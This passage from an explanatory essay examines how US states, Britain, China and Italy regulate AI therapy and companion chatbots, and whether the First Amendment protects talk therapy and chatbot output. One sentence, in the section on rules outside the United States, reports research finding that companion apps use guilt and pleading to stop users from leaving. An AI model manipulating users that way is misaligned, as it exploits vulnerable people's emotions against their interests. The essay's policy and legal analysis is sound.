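Both sides of the debate over California's bill pointed to the shortage of therapists. According to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers, and growing numbers of people are turning to chatbots. So (2026) reports in *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* that TechNet, which represents technology companies, argued that in a shortage the bill would put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that get patients into care faster. TechNet's argument is strongest on screening and weaker on the ban on chatbots that call themselves therapists, because that ban wouldn't have delayed anyone's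 appointment.

The bill's supporters also had jobs to protect. Its sponsors included the state associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Padilla said the bill would stop AI from replacing licensed professionals. Protecting patients and protecting therapists' incomes can justify the same rule, so the sponsors' support is weak evidence that it would make patients safer.

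Some of the bill's aims became law when Newsom signed AB 1979. It bars AI from independently performing functions legally reserved for licensed clinicians and brings health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law, as Nonalgorithmic explains.

### The same conversation under another name

A therapy law may apply to a therapy chatbot but not to other AI products that have similar conversations with users. Suppose a man types that he wakes at four every morning and thinks his work is pointless. A therapy chatbot asks him to write the thought down and look for evidence against it. A coaching app asks him to do the same but calls the thought a limiting belief. A prayer app suggests reading a psalm about despair, then asks whether the thought still seems true. An AI companion says it was worried about him and asks why he thinks so. Any of these conversations could help him,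 or keep him from seeing a doctor about depression.

SB 903 would have left most of this gap open. It defined psychotherapy as services to diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder, and excluded guidance meant to promote general well-being. It also exempted religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. The religious exemption covered only clergy and other religious leaders, so an AI Jesus wouldn't have qualified, but it wouldn't have needed the exemption unless someone presented it as treatment.

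The Illinois definition is wider because it includes services that "improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. Read literally, it could cover a coaching app that promises to reduce stress, and perhaps an unlicensed human coach who makes the same promise. But Illinois has much the same exemptions as SB 903 did, so a company can reduce its risk by calling the product self-help.

Lawmakers can't easily close the gap, because therapy shares its language with friendship, religion and self-help books. A definition of therapy broad enough to cover a prayer app would risk covering parish priests too. That leaves defining therapy by what the seller claims, as Tennessee does, or regulating the chatbot's behaviour, as the companion laws do. Regulating behaviour looks more promising for users in crisis, because a duty to recognise a crisis applies whatever the company calls its app.

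A strict therapy law could also push people towards products with fewer safeguards. When Ash left Britain, more survey respondents moved to general-purpose AI than to therapists. Banning specialised apps while allowing general chatbots might well have the same effect.

### Rules outside the United States

British regulators also look at what a company says its software is for. An app intended to diagnose or treat a mental illness will generally count as a medical device, and its maker must show that it is safe and works as claimed. An app intended to support general well-being may not count as one. Whether a chatbot is a medical device can therefore depend on how its maker describes it, and uncertainty about this led to Ash's withdrawal.

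In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI that would make companies remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over when a user talks explicitly about suicide. Companies would also have to offer an easy way out of emotional companionship services and couldn't obstruct a user who wanted to leave. The ban on obstruction would cover the guilt and pleading that De Freitas and colleagues found in five companion apps. Italy has used privacy law instead. Its data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, partly for inadequate checks on users' ages.

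### Whether talk therapy is speech

American states have less freedom than China or Italy to regulate conversation, because the First Amendment restricts government control of speech. Until recently, some courts gave professional advice weaker protection. The Supreme Court rejected that exception in 2018 and applied the same principle to therapy in March 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who used only conversation, had challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy", which tries to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court ruled 8–1 in her favour and held that talk therapy is protected speech, as the libertarian magazine Reason explains. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that therapy is medical treatment delivered through speech.

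Elizabeth Brokamp, a therapist, has gone to court over whether a state can require a licence for therapy at all. She treated clients in New York and Washington, D.C., by video during the pandemic. When the emergency rules ended, both jurisdictions told her to get a local licence, and she sued them. She lost in New York but won in the federal district court in Washington, and that ruling is on appeal. Her lawyers, from the Institute for Justice, argue that the First Amendment forbids licensing requirements for every occupation that consists of speech.

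The outcome may depend on whether a licensing law is content-based, meaning that it restricts speech because of what the speaker says. Courts apply a much stricter test to such laws than to rules about when, where or how people speak. In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down a Chicago ban on picketing near schools because the ban exempted labour disputes. In 1989 it upheld a rule requiring performers at a Central Park venue to use the city's sound equipment and technician, since the rule applied whatever they played.

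Brokamp's best argument is that her words need a licence only because of their subject. A friend or a coach may talk to the same grieving woman every week and give her the same advice. If the coach can charge for that without a licence, the difference is that Brokamp's work is called treatment for a mental disorder. Washington can answer that its law applies whatever the therapist advises. A licensed therapist may encourage a client to leave her husband or to stay with him. The licence covers paid relationships in which clients can't easily judge quality, and it gives someone like Marta a board to complain to. The federal appeals court that ruled against Brokamp in New York took a similar view.

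Washington's argument fits the precedents better. Colorado took a side in a debate by allowing counselling that affirmed a young person's identity and banning counselling that tried to change it, whereas a general licensing law takes no side. In *Chiles*, Justice Elena Kagan wrote separately that a law restricting a subject without favouring a side would raise a harder question. Brokamp still has a serious case, because the line between coaching and therapy depends partly on what the conversation is about.

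The exemptions in the new AI laws could make those laws harder to defend. A challenger could compare a therapy law that exempts explicitly faith-based counselling with Chicago's picketing ban, which exempted labour disputes. A state that removed the exemption would be regulating clergy and would invite a religious freedom challenge.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech. A company can argue that the words express choices it made in training, or that users have a right to receive them. A state can reply that no person chose a particular sentence, such as one about lithium, and that it is regulating a product's design. The preliminary ruling in the Character.AI case left the question open.

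Laws like Tennessee's are the safest, because the First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading advertising. Utah's disclosure rules also look fairly secure, since courts usually let states require companies to state plain facts about what they sell. Illinois's law is more vulnerable because it limits therapy to licensed professionals, so it relies partly on the licensing power that Brokamp is challenging. If people gained a right to offer talk therapy without a licence, Illinois would need to show that software poses dangers that an unlicensed person doesn't. It could argue that one faulty model can reach many people, and that there is no individual whom a court could question or punish.
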